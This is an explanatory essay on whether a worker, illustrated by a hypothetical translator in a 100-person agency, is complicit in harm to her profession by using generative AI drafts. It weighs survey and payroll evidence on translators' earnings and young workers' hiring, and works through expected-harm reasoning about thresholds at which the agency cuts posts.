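# Is it wrong to use AI tools at work? Complicity, individual choice and harm to one's profession

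## What is the moral objection to using AI at work, and what is the reply?

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is software that produces text, images, code or speech on request. Developers make it by training a model, a large statistical program, on human work such as books, articles, illustrations, source code and video transcripts. In a February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees, 13% said they used AI daily and 28% said they used it at least a few times a week (Gallup, 2026). Adoption means a worker's regular use of generative AI in paid work, whether the worker chose it or the employer required it.

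Some workers refuse to use AI tools on moral grounds, because they believe it would help to damage their own trade through lost jobs, lower pay and the unpaid use of colleagues' work as training material. They think this would make them complicit, which means sharing responsibility for a harm that other people mostly caused, as a lookout does for a burglary. The standard reply is that one translator or programmer who abstains changes nothing, so one who uses the tools isn't complicit.

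### An agency with 100 translators

Suppose a translation agency with 100 translators has bought an AI system that drafts a translation of any document in seconds. For now, each translator may either correct the draft, which is quicker, or work from scratch. Some already use the drafts, but one translator, Judit, hasn't decided. She expects that if most of her colleagues use them, the agency will keep fewer translators or pay less per page. She also knows that the agency looks at total output and that she is only one of its 100 translators.

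The case resembles what is already happening in translation. Translators call correcting machine translations post-editing. In the essay *What about AI?*, Martin, who translates novels and video games, says clients treat this work as mere proofreading and halve the pay. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* summarises results from the *European Language Industry Survey*, which found that more than 30% of professional translation businesses used machine translation in 2023, 40% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025. 404 Media's *HarperCollins Will Use AI to Translate Harlequin Romance Novels* reports a claim by two French translators' groups that HarperCollins France had been telling its Harlequin translators that machines would replace them in 2026, with freelancers checking the output. The groups, ATLF and En chair et en os, called on book workers, publishers and readers to refuse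 machine translation altogether in their joint statement, *Bradage de la traduction* (2025).

Some of these tools, such as DeepL, are neural machine translation systems, which only translate, and others are general chatbots. CEATL, the European council of literary translators' associations, counts both as AI in a survey of translators, and Martin objects to both. The distinction hardly matters for Judit, since she would be correcting a draft with either.

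### The two arguments

The complicity objection runs like this:

1. Generative AI is harming the profession.
2. A worker who adopts generative AI contributes to that harm, or takes part in it.
3. It is wrong to contribute to a harm, or to take part in it, without sufficient justification.

Therefore a worker who adopts generative AI without sufficient justification acts wrongly.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, chiefly about displacement, meaning the loss of jobs, commissions or pay because AI does work that people were paid to do. Someone who thinks the harm is small, or that other causes explain it, can reject the argument at this premise. Premise 3 is a moral claim that allows exceptions for justified use. If Judit would lose her flat by refusing, that may well be justification enough, so the conclusion doesn't condemn everyone who uses a chatbot at work. It commits the objector only to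 the weaker claim that using AI needs a justification, and presumably a better one the worse the harm is.

Most of the trouble is in premise 2, where the word "or" joins contributing to a harm with taking part in it. People contribute to a harm if they make it bigger or more likely. They take part in it if they play a role in the practice that produces it, even if the result would have been the same without them. Judit takes part as soon as the agency counts her corrected drafts in its totals, but it is much less obvious whether she contributes. De Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, makes nearly the same distinction in discussing whether universities should restrict students' use of AI. One group of arguments depends on a university's policy having measurable effects, and the other on symbolic participation in a harmful system being wrong.

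The no-difference reply is shorter:

1. The harm to the profession would be the same whether or not this worker adopts generative AI.
2. If a harm would be the same without an act, the act is not wrong on account of that harm.

Therefore this worker's adoption is not wrong on account of the harm to the profession.

Someone who gives this reply can agree that AI is wrecking translation. They dispute the objector's second premise, particularly the claim that Judit contributes anything to that harm. If the premise is only that she takes part in the harm, the factual half of the reply doesn't help, because she obviously would be taking part. The replier then has to rely on the moral half, which holds that taking part in a harm isn't wrong if it leaves the harm exactly as it was. The two sides can therefore argue about whether her choice really changes nothing and whether that would be enough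 to clear her. The reply addresses only harm to the profession. Judit would still wrong a client who paid for human work if she passed off a machine's draft as her own.

The reply comes most naturally to consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is right depends on how good or bad its consequences are. *Ask an ethicist* (Finlay, 2025) discusses this view alongside theories of duty and virtue for a worker wondering about AI. If two acts have the same consequences, a consequentialist has no reason to call one worse. But a consequentialist might also reject the reply by denying that the consequences are the same, and people who strongly dislike consequentialism make the reply too.

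Bowman's *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026) is the clearest example. Bowman, an academic at the University of British Columbia, calls utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, a stupid framework, mainly because people use it to justify doing harm. His own rule is that you must not cause harm, however small, when a harmless option is open to you. He answers the argument that AI puts people out of work by saying that one individual's use "probably doesn't put anyone out of a job". He adds, as separate arguments, that unemployment isn't always bad for a person, that executives may be blaming AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, and that a profit-seeking manager does the firing. The first two count against premise 1 of the objection, and the third concerns who is responsible.

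Bowman's version of the reply is easier to refute than a consequentialist's would be. If Judit's use turned out to do a tiny amount of harm, a consequentialist could still say that the time she saves outweighs it. Bowman can't say this because he counts any avoidable harm as unethical, so his permission to use the tools depends on that use doing no harm at all. He wavers on this point in an addendum, where he concedes there is a "pretty compelling argument" that mere use may generate usage figures which keep investment flowing into an industry he thinks harmful.

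The *New York Times* advice column Work Friend, which Big Medium quotes at length, gave a looser form of the reply. A reader who found AI immoral asked what to do at work. The columnist told him that his decision "won't make a huge difference to the tech companies" and suggested using AI in limited ways while joining a labour or climate group. This is sensible as comfort, but the argument has two gaps. A difference can be real without being huge. And if the worry is about colleagues, the effect on technology companies is the wrong test, because a choice that OpenAI would never notice might be easy to see in a firm of 100 people. Refusers hear the columnist's claim often enough that *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026), an essay that goes through common defences of AI one at a time, includes it.

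### Wrong, blameworthy, unwise, or somebody else's job

Suppose someone proves to Judit that the drafts will put her colleagues out of work. That bears on whether it is wrong for her to use them, but it doesn't settle whether she would be to blame, whether she has some reason to abstain that falls short of a duty, or what the agency or the government ought to do. People often confuse these four questions and treat a good answer to one as settling the others.

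An excuse removes the blame for a wrong act, but the act is still wrong. Martin calls for "outright refusal" by translators who are in a position to refuse, but he won't judge those whose employers push post-editing on them. He acknowledges that he is lucky to have enough work and publishers who pay decently. He leaves open whether the translators under pressure have only an excuse or have a justification, which would mean they don't act wrongly at all. That difference matters for premise 3. The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) separates three senses of it: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and owing other people reasons for what one does. Judit might owe her colleagues an explanation without being guilty of anything.

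People can also have a reason to abstain from using AI tools even if using them isn't wrong. Bowman doubts that paying for a subscription does any harm, yet he largely refuses to pay for one (he has spent $10 on experiments), partly because refusing can start conversations and change minds. Judit could fully accept the no-difference reply and still prefer to translate from scratch instead of using the drafts, to keep her skill or because she likes the work.

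Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that placing moral responsibility on users is often unjustified and gets in the way of systemic change, much as talk of responsible consumption drew attention away from climate politics. That may be right about public debate, but it doesn't settle what Judit should do with the file on her desk this morning. She could think that the government should regulate AI in translation and that she should use the drafts until it does, or that regulation is hopeless and she should refuse anyway.

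### Who refuses, and on what grounds

In Gallup's February survey, 43% of non-users in organisations where AI is available said they were ethically opposed to using it, compared with 25% of infrequent users (Kemp, 2026, *AI in the Workplace*). Slightly more of the non-users, 46%, said they preferred to keep working as they do now. The figures don't show what the ethical opposition is about. Refusers' own essays are more useful for that, and lost jobs are less prominent in them than the complicity objection would suggest.

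Martin comes closest to the objection as stated. He writes about halved fees, illustrators who lose commissions when a client generates a whole corporate identity with AI, and developers who copied artists' work without asking. But the first reason he gives is that AI is a poor tool and he enjoys doing the work himself.

In a section headed "Complicity", *Why I don't use generative AI*, an essay by an academic programmer, starts from Bowman's argument that it is unethical to give the AI industry power, but takes a stricter view of mere use. It argues that companies track usage, so every request shows them that people want the product. The author also worries about influencing other people. Honesty would require the author to disclose any generated work they published, but the disclosure would also act as an endorsement, and readers who adopted the tool wouldn't adopt the author's private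 scruples with it. The author has wondered whether to use the tools because all their peers seemed to find them useful, and does not want to add to that "mass effect".

This responds directly to the no-difference reply, since one person's use could make a difference by influencing others. In Judit's agency, each translator who takes the drafts makes it a little more normal for the next one to do so. The author, though, mostly fears helping deception along and steering someone's money to a harmful company. An argument about the profession would have to show that the same influence leads to lost jobs or lower pay.

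*Why I Don't Use AI* (Balaam, 2025), a piece in a programmers' magazine, gives four ethical reasons: environmental damage, the exploitation of badly paid workers who label training data, biased and dangerous output, and the unfair use of creative work. Only the last is a harm to the people whose work the models imitate, including programmers. Job cuts appear near the end under "other reasons", where Balaam complains that employers will use AI as an excuse for them. The environmental argument comes first, as it does for many people who refuse to use AI. Like the complicity objection, it concerns many small acts that add up to one large harm, and the same reply can be made to it. But environmental damage harms everyone, so the argument gives translators, whose work the models imitate, no more reason to abstain than it gives dentists.

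#### The comparison with veganism

People who abstain from AI on principle are sometimes called "AI vegans". The programmer Simon Willison described the idea in a 2022 blog post, according to *Generative AI vegetarianism* (2026), whose author prefers the milder label in the title. The author avoids AI tools wherever possible, citing damage to writers, illustrators and musicians among other reasons, but deliberately criticises systems rather than individuals. The author's day job includes helping people use AI tools to make government data more accessible.

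In Georgia Tech's *'AI Veganism'*, published in July 2025, David Joyner, an associate dean at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares common motives for avoiding AI with three common motives for veganism. He likens concern about creators who never agreed to the use of their work to concern about how animals are treated. He also likens concern about the electricity and water that data centres consume to concern about farming's environmental damage, and the worry that relying on AI weakens one's thinking to worry about one's health. Reluctance towards a new technology normally fades as people get used to it, but his main prediction is that at least some people will keep refusing AI because their reasons, like a vegan's, don't fade with familiarity.

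The comparison with veganism helps because vegans have long had to answer the no-difference reply too. One shopper who stops buying chicken doesn't visibly change how many chickens farmers raise. But the comparison is weaker in two respects. The harm vegans object to falls on animals, whereas Judit belongs to the group that the drafts threaten, so by using them she may be harming herself along with her colleagues. Her manager can also tell her to use the drafts, while few people have a manager who can tell them to eat meat.

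#### What scientists who program gave as reasons

People who write essays on this subject have unusually firm opinions. For *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed a more ordinary group, 868 researchers who write code as part of their science, in July and August 2025. They asked those who had never tried AI coding tools, or had tried them and given up, why, and received 210 written answers. Ethical concerns and the wish to develop one's own skill each appeared in 45 answers. Lack of need (42), inefficiency (41) and inaccuracy (40) were nearly as common. The team then sorted the ethical concerns by type, and one answer could count under several types.

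| Ethical reason for not using AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| Environmental cost | 25 |
| Practices of AI companies and how they train and sell their models | 24 |
| General mistrust of AI systems | 13 |
| Worse code in circulation everywhere | 5 |
| Conflict with professional standards | 5 |
| Loss of programming skill among people at large | 2 |

The table has no separate row for lost jobs or lower pay. The second row includes people who called the training of AI theft, a charge that is part of the complicity objection, and it is broad enough that it may also include a few remarks about employment. Still, job displacement was clearly not a leading reason for these people.

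I'd be wary of carrying that over to translators.

The respondents were a convenience sample, nearly all at American universities, and only 21 of the 868 identified as research software engineers. Most are paid to do biology, engineering or social science and write code as part of that work, so they are not the people who would be displaced if AI replaced programmers.

#### Guilt and solidarity among queer artists

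For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. Eight had never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one sometimes. Nine disliked or strongly disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. The researchers had advertised on Reddit and Twitter for people with positive or negative attitudes, but most of the participants were sceptical. They don't claim that the group represents queer artists in general.

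One participant, who writes fan fiction and embroiders, felt guilty about once asking a chatbot to explain a technical concept. She described it as "almost a type of betrayal" of her values, because AI art had taken jobs and the developers had trained the model without people's consent. A 21-year-old Czech artist similarly told Euronews Next that continuing to use AI would be "a kind of betrayal" of others like her. Nobody lost a commission because the fan-fiction writer looked up a technical term, and she doesn't suggest that anyone did. Her sense of betrayal therefore makes more sense if premise 2 means that taking part is itself wrong than if it means that an act is wrong only when it makes the harm worse. That doesn't show her guilt is warranted, since people also feel guilty about harmless things.

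Taylor and colleagues interpret this kind of non-use as solidarity with other artists and a refusal to let AI become normal. Several participants thought that using AI for your own purposes might be fine, but that using it for profit or in ways that put someone out of work was much worse. By that standard, Judit's case is one of the harder ones to justify, because she would be using the drafts for pay in the trade they threaten. Another participant wished that artists would argue less about whether to use AI and more about workers' rights in creative industries.

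Participants said that people also enforced solidarity by publicly calling out images they suspected were AI-generated. They often counted the fingers on a figure's hands, because image models at the time often drew the wrong number. This norm was meant to protect artists, but it made extra work for some whom strangers wrongly accused of using AI. They began recording time-lapse videos of themselves drawing, or adopted a more distinctive style, so that they could defend themselves.

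Only one of the 15 made a living mainly from art, which limits what we can learn from the interviews about refusing when rent depends on the work. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) covers people closer to Judit's position. Most of the professionals in that survey strongly disliked generative AI and chose not to use it, and some had stopped using it as they learned more about the ethical concerns. But clients and employers kept bringing it into their work. One 3D artist who doesn't use image generators said clients had sent AI images as the starting point for a commission.

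## How much harm has generative AI done to people's professions?

The first premise of the complicity objection is that generative AI is harming the profession. Judit's agency could dismiss translators, stop taking on new ones, pay less per page, or have translators correct machine translations instead of writing their own. These harms fall on different people, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

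The objection also depends on how the harm comes about. Translators may contribute to it by using AI drafts, because each of them then gets through more pages and the agency needs fewer people. The agency may also cut posts or rates whatever its translators do. Or a client may translate a manual with a chatbot instead of calling the agency. The illustrators Martin writes about lost commissions in this way, which could happen whether or not they used AI themselves. So AI could have destroyed thousands of jobs in a trade even if the workers' own use of it contributed nothing.

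### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms, to follow the same set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026. These employers had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could do their tasks, and divided them into fifths.

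Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%.

Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. Total employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the whole sample, so these figures show no sign of mass job losses. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because many lost jobs they already had. After 2022 they left or lost jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large where exposure was high as where it was low.

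This fits awkwardly with the objection as workers usually put it, because the people who lose out in the payroll data are graduates whom nobody hired, rather than current colleagues. A worker in an office where everyone still has a job could conclude that AI had done no harm there. The objector can reasonably reply that a profession which stops admitting beginners is in trouble even if its current members are comfortable. But the harm then falls mostly on people hoping to enter Judit's profession, rather than on those she already works with.

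Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their paper, the three economists write that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively". They did test several other explanations. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap about the same, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, also barely changes it.

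Education is harder to account for, because exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. The true gap may be closer to 9, with the rest caused by something that affected graduates in general, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or a degree may certify the sort of textbook knowledge that AI reproduces well, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. The gap also appears among occupations with few graduates, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

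The timing also makes AI's effect hard to isolate. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic and began to lose ground in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Among young workers, they have since fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took their relative position below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a return to normal alone wouldn't explain.

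The ADP payroll sample also covers only some of the country's workers. The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The finding therefore looks fairly reliable for office professions and much less so for other workers.

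Other economists blame remote work. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between exposure to AI and employment weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and found that exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They suspect the results differ because the two studies used different data.

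### Other American evidence on jobs and pay

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. This is the largest recent estimate. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off, which matches the payroll data.

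But the report gets its figure of 1.5 million missing jobs by extending the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracting the 31.9 million that exist. If growth was going to slow anyway, some of those 1.5 million jobs would be missing even without AI. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as possible causes of a slowdown. It also gives a more specific figure for job advertisements: in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

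The American studies differ most on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, though their figures leave out bonuses, overtime and commissions. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, instead tracks new graduates by how exposed their degree subject is. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Both results could be right, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop doesn't lower programmers' average pay in the payroll data.

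In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found almost the reverse of the payroll result. Real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The loss was concentrated among the lowest earners. Like the payroll study, theirs compares occupations that differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

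Some studies have more positive results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, cites work by Johnston and Makridis on US data through 2024 that associates exposure to AI with rising employment across whole sectors. It also cites Tucker's contrasting finding that hiring of people early in their careers fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT appeared, though some of those trends may have begun earlier. The two findings are compatible, since a sector can grow while hiring fewer beginners. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, beginning in 2022. Those declines are hard to attribute to ChatGPT, which was released on November 30 of that year.

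### Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't

These studies all compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so they can't show whether anyone in a given office actually used AI. Comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't would be better for the moral question, and *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) did that in Denmark.

The two economists surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, software developers, office clerks and teachers, but not translators. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The economists then used difference-in-differences, measuring how much adopters' earnings changed after chatbots arrived and subtracting the change for comparable non-adopters.

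The average effect on earnings, hours and wages was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day. The economists also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't, and found no difference in employment, hiring, departures or the total wage bill. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark as it has in the United States, but the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This seriously weakens the claim that using AI in an office keeps beginners from getting jobs there.

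Some kinds of harm would have shown up if they were large. If adopters had been taking work from non-adopters in the same occupation, the two groups' earnings should have diverged. A noticeable drop in the staff needed at offices with many chatbot users should also have shown up in the workplace comparison.

Comparing workers who use AI with workers who don't will miss a fall in pay that affects both groups equally. Suppose that translators at Judit's agency use AI drafts, the agency lowers its prices, and a rival agency has to match them. Judit's pay falls from €20 a page to €15, and so does the pay of a translator at the rival who has never used a chatbot. Because the two still earn the same, a study that compared them would find that adoption had no effect on earnings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a general version of this concern about studies that compare firms that adopt AI with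 firms that don't. They add that firms may change their hiring because they expect AI to arrive, which would blur the comparison further, and that firms that adopt AI may already differ from the rest.

The Danish records also stop two years after ChatGPT's release, and the American gap among young workers has widened since. The finding of no effect in 2024 is good evidence that ordinary chatbot use was not yet severely damaging these 11 occupations, but it is weaker evidence about 2026.

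Workers' use of AI was also hard to separate from employers' decisions. About 40% of Danish workers had used chatbots at work where the employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training. The figure was 93% where the employer did all three. This comparison can't show how much of the difference employers caused, but they evidently often influence whether workers adopt chatbots.

### Translators: less work, lower rates and more correcting

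The ADP figures cover full-time employees, but at least about half of the translators who answer professional surveys are freelancers. Most of the evidence on freelance translators comes from those surveys, in which they report how their work has changed and often what they think changed it. This evidence is weaker than payroll data because translators with a grievance may be more likely to respond, there is no comparison group, and freelancers may not know why a client stopped hiring them.

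In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, ran a survey on generative AI. More than a third of the translators had lost work because of it and more than four in ten had lost income, according to Book Business' *Survey finds generative AI proving major threat to the work of translators*. Belgian figures for 2024 are more mixed. Of 114 members of the professional federation, just over a third had lower turnover than in 2023, just under a third had higher turnover, and 31.6% had the same, according to The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025). Those proportions can't show whether the trade as a whole earned less, since they don't include the size of the gains and losses.

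The mood is similarly divided in Britain. *How Are You Feeling About 2026?* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reports a quick poll by the Chartered Institute of Linguists in which 42% of respondents were pessimistic about their work and nearly a third were optimistic, but it doesn't give the number of respondents. In the comments, one translator said their main agency had already halved its post-editing rates and was asking for a further cut. Another was leaving after 28 years. A third had recently turned work away and wondered if clients were discovering the pitfalls of AI. Interpreters, who work with live speech, seemed less affected.

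*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports on a survey of Quebec's professional association for translators, carried out in November and December 2025. Roughly 2,750 members were invited, and 175 completed the long questionnaire. Many respondents reported losing work, and more agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. But feelings about AI in translation were most often mixed (44%), and slightly more people were positive than negative.

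Quebec also provides a small example of the problem with first jobs. Of the 48 respondents who were in a position to supervise a student placement, 23 were now less willing to do it or unwilling altogether. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but such reluctance would hurt beginners. It would also be the experienced translators' own choice, which even a translator who never uses AI could make.

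Declining job quality is harder to measure than lost work, but complaints about it are fairly consistent. Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026) surveyed 381 of its members and found moderately high satisfaction overall, but low scores for control over their work and the sustainability of their careers. Post-editing, or correcting machine translations, was associated with lower wellbeing and thoughts of leaving among those who faced unclear rates and had little say in how agencies organised the work. ITI thinks agencies are more likely to keep translators engaged if they have transparent rates and really involve them. If that's right, much of the harm comes from the terms agencies set, and post-editing needn't be miserable in itself.

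Many of these complaints are older than generative AI. Neural machine translation arrived in 2016. In a French survey from 2022, which Bowker and Rodrigues summarise, 57% of translators already refused post-editing because they found it dull or badly paid, and 38% were dissatisfied with their situation, mainly because of low rates and too little work. *Is it AI or PE that worry translation professionals*, a study of translators' written answers about the future, also found that their main worries were long-standing problems with post-editing. Chatbots may still have done harm, but ChatGPT can't be responsible for the whole fall in rates since 2016, because it didn't exist for several of those years.

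### Whose use of AI does the damage?

There is a decent case that AI is making it harder to start a career in office jobs exposed to it, and that various kinds of machine translation have left many translators with less work, income or enjoyment of the job. The case that existing jobs have been lost on a wide scale is weak. The complicity objection also requires some connection between the harm and workers' own use of AI, and the evidence is thinnest for that connection.

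In the translators' surveys, clients are the most visible cause. Belgian translators lost revenue partly because clients switched to AI services, and Judit could not have prevented that by translating from scratch. Quebec translators often reported clients who insisted on AI-based tools, though that demand takes effect only if a translator accepts the job on those terms. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, has also announced that it will cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. Bowker and Rodrigues mention this as a reason to worry about the profession's future, but the announcement alone doesn't show how much of the cut is due to AI.

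The most suggestive American evidence on workers' own use of AI comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used published data in which Anthropic sorts requests by the occupation whose tasks they resemble, and by whether people delegate a task to the model or work on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where delegation was common. Each additional standard deviation of delegation, a measure of how much occupations typically differ, went with a drop of about 10%. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising. This pattern might suggest, but does not establish, that workers who delegate whole tasks to AI are eliminating junior posts.

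The usage data record what a request was about, but not whether a member of the profession made it. A request to translate a lease counts towards translation whether it came from a translator or a landlord. The later data also include requests from companies' own software, so a single number combines use by professionals, customers and companies. The payroll study can't separate these by firm either, because ADP's records don't identify the firms. The decline was sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, but those people may be employers and customers as well as members of the profession.

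The Belgian and British surveys of translators don't show whether those who used AI drove down anyone else's rates. In Belgium, 85% of translators used AI themselves, but that doesn't mean their use caused the fall in turnover. Translators who had lost clients might have taken up AI to work faster and make up the income, or AI use might have risen and turnover fallen because the tools got better. Among the British translators in early 2024, 37% had used generative AI to support their work, and 8% had done so because a publisher or other commissioner asked them to.

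A better test would compare cities where most translators accepted the drafts with cities where most refused them, while clients in both had access to the same tools. It would track every translator's earnings, including those of translators who left. If rates fell equally everywhere, clients and agencies would be doing the damage without the translators' help. If rates fell further where most translators had accepted the drafts, the objector would have evidence that workers' collective adoption harms the profession.

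## Does one worker's use of AI make any difference?

Even if translators who adopt AI are together harming their profession, Judit could argue that she is only one of 100 at her agency and that the outcome will be the same whatever she does. Philosophers call it collective harm when many people's acts together produce a harm but no single act seems to cause it. They have mostly discussed it with examples about driving and buying chicken, and their arguments need some adjusting to apply to an office.

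### Why it might make none

The best-known defence of the no-difference reply is Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005), which considers taking a gas-guzzling SUV for a Sunday afternoon drive just for fun. He admits that this feels wrong to him and looks for a moral principle that would explain why. One candidate, according to University of Colorado course notes, is that an act is wrong if it harms others, but global warming will apparently be just as bad whether or not he goes for the drive. He examines other principles too, and concludes that no defensible one shows that individuals are obliged to reduce their emissions.

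This conclusion is only about whether there is a duty. According to *It's Not My Fault*, a College of Charleston outline of the argument, he allows that it is morally better not to waste petrol, that people who don't waste it deserve praise, and that publicly condemning wasteful driving might be justified. Someone who applied this to translation could admire Judit for refusing the drafts, and think translators' associations right to condemn them, while denying that she has any duty to refuse. The example is also a single Sunday afternoon drive, and years of commuting would be a fairer comparison with using AI at work.

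Bowman claims that one person's use of AI probably puts nobody out of work, but he offers no real support for this. He argues at more length that using a chatbot doesn't strengthen the AI industry, which he thinks does harm by taking power away from labour. In his view, the industry runs on investors' money and debt, and subscription revenue hardly matters. Since most subscriptions appear to lose the companies money, a boycott might even leave them better off.

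Bowman even claims that the industry would keep all its power if everyone on earth boycotted it. That would clear all users together, whereas the no-difference reply only clears each of them separately. But the claim is hard to believe, because investors and lenders finance AI companies in the expectation of customers and would presumably stop if there were none. It is much more plausible that a single subscription makes no difference to the industry's power.

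De Fine Licht argues that even a whole university may be too small to affect AI companies. Developers build general-purpose models for everyone, so they wouldn't train fewer just because one university restricted its students' use. He thinks this holds even if we count small chances of causing harm, because the chance here is practically zero. If he's right, Judit certainly can't affect how many models OpenAI trains. But she may be able to affect her agency, which has only 100 translators and counts the pages they translate.

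Bowman's claim about jobs also contains the word "probably", and a small chance of doing serious harm can be enough to make an act wrong. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, gives the example of pointing a gun at someone and pulling the trigger when only one of several chambers is loaded. The victim will probably be unharmed. Bowman forbids any avoidable harm, however small, and holds people responsible only for what they can reasonably foresee, but he doesn't explain how his rule applies to risks. If it forbids pulling the trigger, he needs to know how likely Judit is to cause a colleague to lose a job.

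### A one in ten chance of costing a post

Suppose the drafts let each translator finish 10% more pages, and the agency's orders stay the same. Ten adopters then do the work of eleven people, so the agency cuts one post for every ten translators who adopt. Judit doesn't know how many of her colleagues are using the drafts. One more adopter usually changes nothing, since the agency cuts six posts whether 63 or 64 people adopt. But when a 70th person adopts, the agency cuts a seventh post. Each multiple of ten is a threshold, a level of total use at which something changes.

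Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, gives the standard consequentialist answer to cases like this. In his example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. Kagan thinks a consequentialist should judge the purchase by its expected effect, even though the purchase will most likely do no harm.

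Judit has a 1 in 10 chance of costing one post and a 9 in 10 chance of costing none:

(1/10 × 1 post) + (9/10 × 0 posts) = 0.1 post

The size of the steps doesn't affect the result. If the agency waited for 20 adopters and then cut two posts, Judit would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the loss of two posts, which is also an expected loss of 0.1 posts.

Kagan shows that the tenth translator to adopt AI is no more responsible for a lost post than the nine before, because only the final number of adopters matters. If exactly 70 adopt, any one of them could have saved the seventh post by abstaining. If 67 adopt, none of them could have saved a post, since six would still have been lost with 66 adopters. If Judit has no idea what the final total will be, there is a 1 in 10 chance that her adoption will bring it to an exact multiple of ten.

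The figure of 0.1 post is also not Judit's share of the blame. Kagan rejects dividing a group's results equally among its members, because belonging to the group doesn't show that your own act had any effect. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. The fifth person's help saved nobody, but equal division credits each person with five lives, so the fifth could justify joining in instead of saving someone else who then dies.

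Since the argument relies on Judit's ignorance, better information could change the answer. Suppose a friend in accounts tells her that exactly 66 colleagues are using the drafts and nobody else will start or stop. If she starts using them, she will be the 67th user, and nobody will lose a job as a result. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection in such a case, unless the act has other effects, such as encouraging other people. If the friend says 69, Judit's use would certainly cause somebody to lose a job.

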